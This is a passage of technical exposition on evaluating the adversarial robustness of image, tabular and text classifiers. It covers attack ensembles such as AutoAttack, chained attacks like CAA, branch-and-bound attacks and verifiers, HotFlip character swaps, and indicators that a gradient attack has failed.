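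Adding an attack to a pool can never lower the number of images the pool breaks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, prove this from the definition of a pool's result on an image, which is the maximum of its members' results (1 for success, 0 for failure). An extra term cannot reduce a maximum. They also prove that returns diminish, in that an attack adds no more new successes to a large pool than to a smaller pool contained in it. Both proofs require each attack to behave the same way whatever else is in the pool, so Liu, Peng and Tang fix the random seeds.

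A chain that reports only its last point has no such guarantee, as image 4 shows. If the tester checks every intermediate point and keeps any success, adding an attack at the end is safe. Adding one at the front is risky because it changes where the later attacks start. For example, B alone breaks image 2, but running A before B does not, even when the tester checks both points.

The guarantee for pools also requires that the new attack have its own steps. If the total budget is fixed, adding an attack leaves fewer steps for the others, and the larger pool may be weaker.

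Pools also help when a test covers several perturbation budgets, because one attack may be strongest at small budgets and another at large ones. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) therefore defines the optimal attack as a pool that uses whichever attack gives the lowest accuracy at each budget. Such a pool is optimal only relative to the attacks considered, so it can still miss many adversarial examples.

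### AutoAttack's four members

AutoAttack is the standard pool for l∞ and l2 tests. It has four members with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
- FAB makes nine runs of 100 steps towards the same nine classes.
- Square Attack makes one run of up to 5,000 forward passes and computes no gradients.

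Unlike PGD and APGD, FAB is a minimum-norm attack. At each step, it estimates the distance from the current point to the boundary between the true class y and the target class t, much as FMN does for its first radius:

distance ≈ |z_t − z_y| / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖

Under l∞, the norm in the denominator is the l1 norm. FAB combines its projections of the current point and the original image, giving the original more weight, up to a cap, when the current point is far from the boundary. A slight overshoot helps the point cross the boundary. After the last step, FAB uses three more forward passes to search the line between the best adversarial example found and the original for one closer to the original.

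FAB has no step size to tune, and large logits do not affect it in exact arithmetic. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the estimated distance by 10, so the distance stays the same. The untargeted version compares the boundaries with all the wrong classes at every step. This takes too much computation and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

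Square Attack finds adversarial examples by trial and error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the l∞ version as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, and set the change in each of its colour channels to +ε or −ε at random.
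3. Clip to the valid pixel range and run the model once.
4. Keep the new square only if it reduces the true class's lead over its closest rival.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop at the first success.

With AutoAttack's settings, the squares that Square Attack changes on a 32 × 32 CIFAR image shrink from 29 pixels wide to 4 during the search. The attack keeps almost every pixel at one of its perturbation limits throughout, because successful l∞ attacks usually end there. It uses only the model's scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

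### What the re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein reported each member's result separately, which shows how the members cover for one another. These are five of their models, with robust accuracy under each attack:

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.81% | 58.12% | 49.25% |
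| CIFAR-10, very large logits | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, discontinuous classifier | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the ResNet-50, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD broke only seven more of the 10,000 test images. With bilateral adversarial training, the attacks broke different images, so accuracy under the whole pool was 2.2 points lower than under its best member alone.

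The discontinuous classifier's output jumps as the input changes, so its gradients are a poor guide for finding adversarial examples. FAB found none, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy, 18.50%, was still far too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

For eight of the 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 30 points below the published figure. In the detailed results it was lower for every model but one, although the paper's introduction gives two exceptions. For that one model, it was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

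Targeted APGD was the most reliable member. It was within 12 points of the best member on every model, while FAB trailed by up to 59 points, Square Attack by up to 70, and APGD with cross-entropy by up to 89.

AutoAttack needs changes for defences that add randomness to the classifier. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie too close to the decision boundary for such defences. With these changes, the remaining attacks reduced accuracy below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than ten percentage points in seven of them.

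### What AutoAttack costs and where it falls short

If an image survives all four attacks, AutoAttack makes about 9,700 forward and backward passes on it: 200 for APGD with cross-entropy, 1,800 for targeted APGD, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per step. Once one attack breaks an image, the later attacks skip it, so the average number of passes depends on how robust the model is. Scionis and colleagues measured averages from 192 to 6,691 passes per image in l∞ tests of 13 models. The model with the lowest average had no robust accuracy, so APGD's first run was enough.

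Scionis and colleagues also compared AutoAttack with their pools of minimum-norm attacks, at AutoAttack's usual budgets. Under l∞, a pool with 12,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on five of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Under l2, their pool matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. It was ahead by 1.5 points on average and by 4.8 points on one ImageNet model. AutoAttack is therefore a stronger benchmark for l∞ than for l2.

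### Building a chain automatically

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known chain, CAA. They call a chain of N attacks a policy:

s(x) = A_N( … A₂(A₁(x; ε₁, t₁); ε₂, t₂) … ; ε_N, t_N)

Each attack A_i has its own budget ε_i and number of steps t_i. The early attacks are meant to make the later ones easier by moving the point away from the original image and close to the decision boundary.

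Each attack in a chain measures its budget from its own starting point, so the changes can add up to more than the test allows. CAA therefore re-projects between attacks, clipping or rescaling the total change to fit the limit. Suppose the overall limit is 8/255 and the first attack raises a pixel by that amount. A second attack with the same budget could raise it to 16/255 above the original, and re-projection would return it to 8/255 above. The second attack could also lower the pixel to its original value, but not to the opposite limit of −8/255. A later attack in a chain may therefore be able to reach only part of the feasible set, whereas every attack in a pool can search all of it.

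For l∞ tests, CAA chooses from six attacks: FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, PGD with the margin loss, MultiTargeted and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. It can also leave a place in the chain empty. Budgets and step counts each take one of eight values, so a chain of three has (8 × 8 × 7)³ possible settings, or about 90 million. Mao and colleagues score a policy by

−(number of images broken) + α · (t₁ + … + t_N)

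where lower is better and α sets the price of a step. They search with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective:

1. Generate 20 random policies and measure the accuracy and cost of each on 4,000 training images.
2. Select parents by comparing policies in small groups and keeping the better ones.
3. Create ten new policies by combining parts of two parents and randomly altering some attacks, budgets or step counts.
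4. Keep the policies that offer the best combinations of low accuracy and low cost, and repeat from line 2 for 40 generations.
5. Choose the final policy with the score above.

With these settings, the search tries about 420 policies. Liu and colleagues point out that the user still has to choose the chain's length and the penalty for each step, and that the best penalty is hard to determine.

### How much chaining adds

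For CIFAR-10, the search chose MultiTargeted with 50 steps, MultiTargeted again with 25, and PGD with the margin loss for 125. Mao and colleagues compared this policy with other attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50:

| Attack | Listed cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 runs | 1,000 | 51.95% |
| MultiTargeted alone | 900 | 50.12% |
| Pool of MultiTargeted, PGD and margin-loss PGD | 800 | 49.58% |
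| PGD from ODI starts, 20 runs | 3,200 | 49.37% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% |
| CAA | 800 | 49.18% |

The policy's step counts add up to 200, but its listed total is 800, probably because MultiTargeted makes a separate run for each of nine target classes (the paper gives this number in an appendix). The total is then 9 × 50 + 9 × 25 + 125 = 800. The same rule explains the 900 listed for MultiTargeted alone, which had 100 steps. But if the search used the scoring formula exactly as printed, it counted only a ninth of the steps MultiTargeted actually ran, which would have favoured that attack.

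The compute listed for AutoAttack, 4,850, is half of 9,700, so the unit appears to be one forward and one backward pass together. This figure applies to an image that survives every attack in the ensemble.

CAA appears to beat AutoAttack with a sixth of the computation, but its lead is only seven images out of 10,000. Square Attack takes up more than half of AutoAttack's computation and contributes almost nothing on this network, though it can be essential on models with useless gradients. A fairer comparison is with targeted APGD alone, which reached 49.32% in Croce and Hein's tests on what appears to be the same network, using 900 of the same units of computation. CAA's lead over it is 14 images.

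The listed compute also excludes the search, which took about three GPU-days. A tester can reuse the policy on many models instead of searching again, and Mao and colleagues found that a new search for each defence lowered accuracy by only about a further 0.1 points on average. But they found the policy using the ResNet-50, so the result on that model does not show how well the policy transfers. On six other CIFAR-10 defences, the reused policy beat AutoAttack by 0.08 to 0.68 points. On two ImageNet models it led by 1.7 and 2.1 points, though they tested only 1,000 images there.

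The comparison with the three-attack pool is closer to a test of chaining itself, because both methods use the same amount of computation (800). CAA beat this pool on all seven CIFAR-10 defences, by 0.20 to 0.86 points. However, Mao and colleagues keep every intermediate result of the chain and count a success if any of them fools the model, so CAA is partly a pool too. They do not report accuracy for the last point alone. The two methods also used different attacks, as the chain ran MultiTargeted twice and left out ordinary PGD. The gap may therefore come from the choice of attacks or from how the steps were divided.

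The paper's other experiments also suggest that the choice of attacks matters. The best of 100 random policies left 52.09% robust accuracy, slightly more than plain PGD, so running attacks in series does not make a strong test if the attacks are poorly chosen. MultiTargeted with 50 steps followed by margin-loss PGD with 100 was stronger than MultiTargeted alone, even though its total was 550 rather than 900 by the same count. Combining different attacks clearly helped here, but running the same two side by side might have helped just as much.

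A later comparison slightly favours pools. Liu and colleagues used an automatic method, AutoAE, to build two pools, one for l∞ and one for l2, and applied them unchanged to 45 defences. For 13 of these, there were published CAA results from policies searched separately for each defence. Robust accuracy was lower under AutoAE on nine, equal on three and higher on one, and no difference exceeded 0.09 points. The comparison did not equalise computation, and AutoAE's candidate attacks included some that CAA lacked, among them FAB and APGD with the DLR loss.

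Neither paper isolates the effect of chaining, because neither ran the same attacks with the same steps both in series and from the original image. For now, the evidence supports choosing varied attacks more strongly than it supports either arrangement. A tester can also use both arrangements by including a chain in a pool of attacks. Adding CAA to AutoAttack as a fifth member could lower the measured robust accuracy but not raise it, and would increase the maximum computation by about a sixth.

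### Why FGSM returns in transfer attacks

The CIFAR-10 policy does not use FGSM, although FGSM needs only one gradient computation. This is unsurprising when the attacker can differentiate through the target model. The later attacks recompute the gradient many times and begin with long steps, so they can quickly overwrite FGSM's perturbation.

Mao and colleagues also searched for policies that transfer, meaning that an attack computed on one model also fools another. For each ordered pair of three adversarially trained networks, they computed the attack on the first and scored it on the second. All six resulting policies begin with FGSM at a small budget of 2/255 or 3/255 and include PGD with momentum. Mao and colleagues suggest that strong attacks often transfer poorly, while FGSM and PGD with momentum transfer better. A long optimisation can exploit details peculiar to the model it runs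 on.

Independent evidence supports the role of momentum. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), examples computed jointly on three networks with a momentum version of iterative FGSM fooled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time. The case for the opening FGSM step is weaker, because Mao and colleagues did not test the policies without it. A genetic search can keep a step that takes almost no compute even if the step has little effect. Their five-attack white-box policy, for instance, ends with an FGSM step of only 1/255.

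The transfer chains beat pools on five of the six pairs, by 0.08 to 0.60 points, and lost by 0.16 points on the other. The search scored every policy on the target model, so an attacker would need to query that model many times to repeat it. Policies found for white-box attacks may transfer less well. In six transfer tests by Liu and colleagues, CAA's examples left the target model's accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 points higher than AutoAE's did.

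### Chaining different kinds of change

Chains have a clearer advantage when the attacks change the image in different ways. Mao and colleagues tested two defences that kept nearly 100% accuracy under image corruptions such as fog, under rotations and shifts, and under SPSA. A chain that applied fog twice and then ran SPSA reduced the accuracy of both defences to around zero. A pool could not have found these images, because no single attack in it combines fog with SPSA's pixel changes. Because the chain tests a larger set of allowed changes, this result does not show that chains are better at searching a fixed feasible set.

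In the same setting, the attacker can also optimise all the changes at once instead of one after another. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, with the order of the changes fixed. Joint optimisation generally succeeded less often, probably because it has to adjust more variables at the same time.

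## Using gradient steps inside tree, evolutionary and discrete search

Most attacks in a pool or chain choose their next move from the local gradient, so they can all fail on an image in the same way. Suppose the input has one coordinate δ between −1 and 1, and the true class leads its rival by

f(δ) = 0.4 − 0.2δ − 1.5 · max(0, −δ − 0.4)

The attack succeeds where f is negative. From the original image at δ = 0, small gradient steps move right and end at δ = 1, where f is still 0.2, so the attack fails. Every run that starts to the right of −0.4, which is 70% of the interval, also ends there. The adversarial examples are near the left end, where f(−1) = −0.3.

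A few random restarts would solve this example, but in thousands of dimensions nearly every start may lead to the same kind of failure. An outer search that does not follow the gradient can rule out a region where the gradient steps fail and run them elsewhere.

### Branch and bound for ReLU networks

The term max(0, −δ − 0.4) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the nonlinear part of many networks. A ReLU is inactive when its input is negative, and its output is then zero. Otherwise it is active, and its output equals its input. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear over the inputs that produce those states, and a linear program finds the smallest lead there exactly. However, N units have 2^N combinations of states, so branch and bound fixes only a few at a time:

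1. Compute a lower bound on the true class's lead over the current region, starting with the whole feasible set.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the region, because it cannot contain an adversarial example.
3. Otherwise, search the region for an adversarial example, for instance with PGD.
4. If the search fails, pick a ReLU that could be in either state and split the region into two branches, one for each state. Repeat from line 1 on both.

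In the example, adding the worst value of each term separately gives a crude bound of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. This is lower than the true minimum of −0.3 because the two worst values occur at opposite ends of the interval. After a split, the inactive branch covers δ ≥ −0.4, where f = 0.4 − 0.2δ is at least 0.2. The search can discard this branch, where all the failed runs were. In the active branch, f = 1 + 1.3δ, and gradient steps lead straight to δ = −1.

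For larger networks, verifiers (programs that try to prove robustness) replace each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and carry the resulting bounds through the layers. Each split removes one of these approximations, so the bounds usually tighten. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) chooses which ReLU to split by estimating how much each ReLU's approximation loosens the bound, which takes about as much computation as one backward pass. It searches for adversarial examples by running FGSM with momentum repeatedly under varied settings.

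PGD can end the search by finding an example, but a branch can't be discarded just because PGD fails to find one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore guides its splits with a point from the bounding step instead. That step gives a linear lower bound on the lead, w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b. Under an l∞ limit, replacing the gradient with w in FGSM's formula and reversing the signs gives the point that minimises this bound. Unlike a gradient, which describes the model at one point, w describes the whole branch. The model may still classify the resulting point correctly, because the bound can be lower than the actual lead.

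### Breaking images that PGD missed

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, had already built an attack that optimises directly over a network's linear regions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, added bounds to guide the search and used gradient attacks to supply it with near misses. Their attack, BaB-Attack, works as follows:

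1. Run PGD from output-diversified starts and collect near misses, which are points where the model is still correct but the true class has only a small lead.
2. Split on eight ReLUs at once, which turns each branch into 256. Bound them all on a graphics processor (GPU), discard those with positive bounds, and continue from a random sample that favours the lowest bounds.
3. In the most promising branches, also fix every ReLU that has the same state in all the near misses. Pass the smaller problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general tool for problems that include yes-or-no choices.
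4. Meanwhile, take one near miss, free the ReLUs whose states differ among the near misses, and keep the rest fixed. The solver then looks for a smaller lead in this neighbourhood.
5. Add the solver's best points to the collection and continue until the attack succeeds or time runs out.

Line 4 changes the state of many ReLUs at once, which can move the search out of a region where gradient steps make no progress. Zhang and colleagues also tried restarting PGD from the near misses, but this did not help because gradient attacks had already optimised those points.

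The BaB-Attack experiments used only hard images. AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, had found no adversarial examples for these images, and a leading verifier could not prove them safe. The table compares BaB-Attack with the mixed-integer solver on its own. Both had an hour per image, and the mean times exclude images on which the attack ran out of time.

| Network | Hard images | Broken by solver alone | Mean time | Broken by BaB-Attack | Mean time |
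|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard images, and the solver alone broke 56. Attacks that search the input directly did much worse, even with larger budgets. Square Attack, with 20 restarts of 7,000 queries, broke seven, and a stronger setting of AutoAttack broke two.

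These successes barely changed the measured robust accuracy. On network F, the 26 new examples lowered it from 21.07% to 20.81%, while the verifier proved only 9.00% of the test images safe. For the 11.8% in between, the attacks found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof of safety. On MNIST A, the attack closed a larger share of the gap between measured and proven robust accuracy, lowering the measured figure from 82.18% to 81.98%, compared with a proven 81.71%.

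Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts separately. On MNIST B, the tree search alone broke six images when bounds guided it and four when it chose branches at random. Adding the search around near misses, which combines gradient attacks with a solver that can flip many ReLUs together, raised the total from six to 31 and so accounted for most of the gain on this network.

### How recent verifiers order the tree

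Verifiers usually run a gradient attack before they build a tree. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes a procedure that runs PGD, computes bounds for the whole region, and then branches. The procedure splits the input range instead of the ReLU states, and it attacks each smaller region again because counterexamples may be easier to find there. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive.

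The order of the branches matters most when an adversarial example exists, since finding one ends the search. A proof of safety has to deal with every branch, whatever the order. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score each unresolved branch by

λ · depth/N + (1 − λ) · bound/lowest bound

where depth is the number of ReLUs already fixed, N is the number in the network, and λ sets the weight of each term. A high score marks a branch that is more likely to contain an example. A deep branch involves less approximation, so a negative bound there is stronger evidence, and a more negative bound suggests a larger violation.

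A very negative bound may also be due only to a loose approximation, so a search that always takes the highest score can spend its time in the wrong part of the tree. Fukuda and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which adds a bonus for less-explored branches. On 552 problems, their verifier was up to 24.7 times faster than the baselines.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score in a verifier named Oliva. One version always follows the branch with the higher score. The other uses simulated annealing, which often picks a branch at random early on and less often as the run proceeds. With λ = 0.5, the depth term has little effect on the score for large networks. At depth 20 in a network of 3,172 ReLUs, it adds only 0.003 to a score that can reach 1.

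Within 1,000 seconds per problem, the greedy version solved 539 of 690 problems and the annealing version solved 510. A first-come, first-served order with the same bounds and splitting rule solved only 276. The annealing version solved 11 problems that the greedy version missed and missed 40 that the greedy version solved.

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 307 of the problems, but that comparison is less informative because the tests ran on an eight-core machine with no GPU listed, and alpha-beta-CROWN gets much of its speed from bounding many branches at once on a GPU. Oliva's published algorithm also does not run PGD and tests only the points that the bounding step proposes, so running PGD first might have solved some of the same problems.

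### Limits on network size

The networks in the Oliva tests had between 512 and 6,756 ReLUs. The six networks in the BaB-Attack table had two convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones, far fewer layers than the ResNet-50 models that testers routinely attack with AutoAttack. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the number of branches, and the looser bounds in larger networks let the search discard fewer of them.

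Training also affects which networks the method can handle. Zhang and colleagues tested a larger residual network whose training had made it easier to verify, and only one of its 10,000 test images remained undecided, but its clean accuracy was only 27.07%. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that the approach also works for networks without ReLUs if suitable bounds can be derived.

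BaB-Attack easily takes minutes per image, while gradient attacks often take seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend filtering the images with faster attacks first. They do not intend the method for vision models too large for current verifiers.

### Gradient attack first, evolutionary search second

Tabular data poses a different problem, because a small change to one column can make the whole row impossible. For example, a hostname cannot be longer than the full web address. Other columns may allow only whole numbers or categories, or the attacker may be unable to change them. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) handles such rules with a gradient attack followed by an evolutionary search. The method is unrelated to Mao and colleagues' CAA, despite the shared abbreviation.

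The gradient part, CAPGD, adapts Auto-PGD. It maximizes the classification loss minus a penalty for each broken rule. It does ten-step runs from the original row and from a random point nearby, and repairs the row after each projection. If a rule defines one column by a formula, such as the ratio of two others, the repair recomputes that column. This can push the row back outside the budget, so the attack counts a success only after checking the distance, the rules and the model's prediction.

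The evolutionary part, MOEVA, is a genetic search that needs no gradients. It resembles the search behind Mao and colleagues' chains, but evolves altered rows instead of attack sequences. It runs only on rows that CAPGD failed to break, for 100 generations of 100 new rows each. MOEVA starts again from the original row, so the two attacks form a pool rather than a chain, with CAPGD running first because it takes less compute.

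Simonetto and colleagues tested five types of network on each of four datasets, with an l2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the share of correctly classified rows that each attack broke and its mean running time, calculated from their results for the five networks:

| Dataset | CAPGD | MOEVA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 63%, 3 s | 63%, 95 s | 70%, 44 s |
| Loan applications | 73%, 3 s | 73%, 70 s | 81%, 37 s |
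| Intensive-care patients | 38%, 3 s | 30%, 61 s | 41%, 45 s |
| Botnet traffic | 0%, 6 s | 32%, 113 s | 32%, 128 s |

On the first three datasets, the combination broke more rows than either CAPGD or MOEVA alone and took less time than MOEVA. Across all the tests, CAPGD broke 477 rows that the search-based attacks missed, and MOEVA broke 953 that the others missed.

The botnet data has 360 rules, and CAPGD did not successfully attack any of its rows, so running it first only added time. More generations helped, but more gradient steps did not. One network's robust accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations, less than 40% after 200 and zero after 1,000, so it had appeared robust only because the search stopped too early. Two other networks stayed at about 95% throughout.

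The repair step helped only on the loan data. Without it, robust accuracy under CAPGD rose from 6.3% to 30.4% on one network and from 2.6% to 17.9% on another. The repair acts only on rules that set a column equal to a formula, but the rules for phishing addresses are inequalities and if-then conditions. Removing Auto-PGD's step-size rule weakened the attack on every network for the phishing, loan and patient data.

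### Ranking text changes with a gradient

In text, an attacker can replace one letter with another but cannot move part of the way between them. A gradient can still suggest which replacement to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a list with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for every other letter. Replacing letter a with letter b changes two entries, so the linear estimate of the change in loss is

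∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The linear estimate of the change in loss that FGSM uses can also score character swaps. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all 13,800 possible single-character replacements. Measuring the loss for each one would take 13,800 forward passes.

HotFlip makes several changes to a text with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions. For each altered text it keeps, it runs the model, recomputes the gradient, and adds the estimated effect of the next change to the text's score. The forward pass shows whether the model now makes an error, but the search still ranks the texts by estimated effects.

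Those estimates can be far off, because a replacement is a large jump. Suppose a model represents each letter by a single number v, the current letter has v = 0, and a replacement changes the loss by v − v³. The slope at zero is 1, so the estimated change is simply v:

| Replacement | v | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.2 | +1.20 | −0.53 |
| q | 0.6 | +0.60 | +0.38 |
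| r | 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| s | −1.2 | −1.20 | +0.53 |

The gradient ranks p first, although swapping in p lowers the loss. If the tester runs the model on the top two candidates and compares the actual losses, q has the higher loss. The best replacement, s, is last in the ranking, so the tester would find it only by evaluating all four. PGD reduces this kind of error by taking smaller steps, but a letter swap cannot be made smaller. The tester can instead evaluate more candidates, or add some at random from lower in the ranking.

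HotFlip used this ranking to attack a character-level news classifier, with a beam of ten and a limit of 10% on the characters it could change. It fooled the model on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong class. When the required confidence was 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. A greedy search, which keeps one candidate at a time, was less effective, especially when the required confidence was high.

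Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the ranking for adversarial training. To save time, they applied all the top-ranked replacements at once after a single backward pass. After this training, the beam search's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, so the one-step examples gave limited protection against the stronger search.

HotFlip found far fewer examples when it replaced whole words in film reviews. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only words with similar representations and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common words such as "the". One or two replacements made the model misclassify 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. With so few permitted replacements per word, a tester can often run the model on every single-word change, which removes the ranking error for one-word attacks.

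## Recognising a search that is stuck

Robust accuracy does not show which surviving images are safe and which ones the search failed to break, so the tester has to examine how the search behaved. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, divided the failures of gradient attacks into six kinds and gave each one an indicator that a program can compute. (Pintor also led the work on FMN.)

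### Checking the gradient before the attack

Two of the failures make a full attack pointless, so the tester checks for them first, on about ten random images.

A search can get stuck because the gradient is unavailable. Part of the model may have no derivative, as with JPEG compression, or rounding may turn the gradient into zeros. The tester can detect this by checking whether the gradient computation returns an error or every entry is exactly zero. Without this check, the tester sees only that the image and the loss never change.

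Ordinary models can have the rounding problem too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble. For one mark, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap so wide that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 kept a usable gradient. When the ResNet-20 was trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, its gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

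The second failure is an unstable gradient, which occurs when the model adds randomness or its loss surface is very rough. The indicator compares the loss at the image, L₀, with the losses L₁, …, L_s at s random points nearby:

V(x) = min(1, (1/s) Σ |L_i − L₀| / |L₀|)

Pintor and colleagues used 100 points within an l2 distance of 0.001 and set the threshold at V = 10%. If L₀ = 2.0 and four nearby losses are 2.1, 1.7, 2.6 and 1.6, the relative changes are 5%, 15%, 30% and 20%. Their average, V, is 17.5%, which is above the threshold, so the indicator is positive. During an attack, the tester would see the loss jump up and down from step to step.

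In their experiments, V averaged at most 3% on the seven models with stable losses, 41% on a model with a rough surface and 100% on one with random inputs. The sampling method matters, though. Instead of drawing from an l2 ball, their pseudo-code draws each pixel's change from an interval 0.001 wide, which moves a CIFAR image about 16 times as far.

A gradient can also be steady but wrong, for example because of a coding error. To check for this, the tester compares the gradient's prediction along a direction v with the measured slope:

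(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

*DRIFT* (2025) applied this check to an ImageNet defence, using ten random directions per image and η between 0.0001 and 0.01. Random directions make the check less sensitive. The median gradient length was 1.67, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction is typically only about 0.004. An absolute error of just 0.004 would then be as large as the slope. The slope along the gradient direction should be 1.67, which makes an error much easier to see.

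Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The attack performed about as well with noise as with the model's gradient, so the gradient gave the search little useful information.

### Reading the record of a run

The next three indicators use the points and losses that the attack recorded.

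**The attack finds an adversarial example but does not return it.** The code instead returns the last point of the run, which the model classifies correctly. The indicator is positive when this happens. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. AutoAttack has a related flaw, because it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. Returning the original weakens transfer tests, where a point that fails on one model might still fool another.

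**Incomplete convergence.** The attack stops while it is still making progress, because it has too few steps or a poor step size. Let B_t be the best loss found up to step t. For an attack that maximises the loss, the indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last k of n steps:

D(x) = (B_n − B_{n−k}) / (B_n − B₀)

Pintor and colleagues used k = 10 and a threshold of 1%. Here is a made-up run, with k = 3 to keep it short:

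| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Best so far | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.20 |

The best loss rose from 1.10 to 1.20 in the last three steps, out of a total rise of 1.00, so D is 10% and the run needs more steps. Suppose the next four losses are 1.16, 1.204, 1.19 and 1.20. The best loss then rises by only 0.004 in the last three steps, D falls to 0.4%, and the indicator is negative.

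A low D shows only that progress has stopped. The earlier run that jumped between 0.03 and 0.06 kept the same best loss indefinitely, so its D would be zero even though it never reached the maximum. A run with a zero gradient also looks converged, which is why the gradient checks come first. A ten-step run with k = 10, however, always has D = 100% if it improves at all.

**Failure to transfer from a substitute model.** Testers sometimes attack a simplified copy of a defence, for instance with the JPEG compression removed, and then try the resulting images on the full model. If an image fools the copy but not the full model, the attack has usually ignored a part of the defence that matters, such as a detector that rejects suspicious inputs.

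### Removing the budget

The sixth failure is a search that gets stuck in a flat region or a poor local maximum. To detect it, Pintor and colleagues ran the attack again without projection, which makes the budget unlimited. Adversarial examples must then exist, because the attack could turn the image into one from another class. The indicator is positive if the attack still fails.

If a test removes only the projection, the step size and number of steps still limit how far the search can go. For example, the original attack on one ensemble defence took ten steps of 0.003. These can move a pixel by at most 0.03, less than the budget of 0.031, so removing the projection made almost no difference. The attack failed on three of ten images, but this may show only that the run was too short.

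A large finite budget gives a cleaner test than an unlimited one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that an l∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into solid grey, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. The number of steps multiplied by the step size should then be at least 0.5. APGD needs separate care with an unlimited budget, because its first step depends on ε, which then has no finite value.

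### Seven evaluations run again

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attacks on seven defences, using 100 images for each. They then fixed the failures that the indicators had found. The table gives robust accuracy under each attack:

| Defence | Indicators positive for the original attack | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
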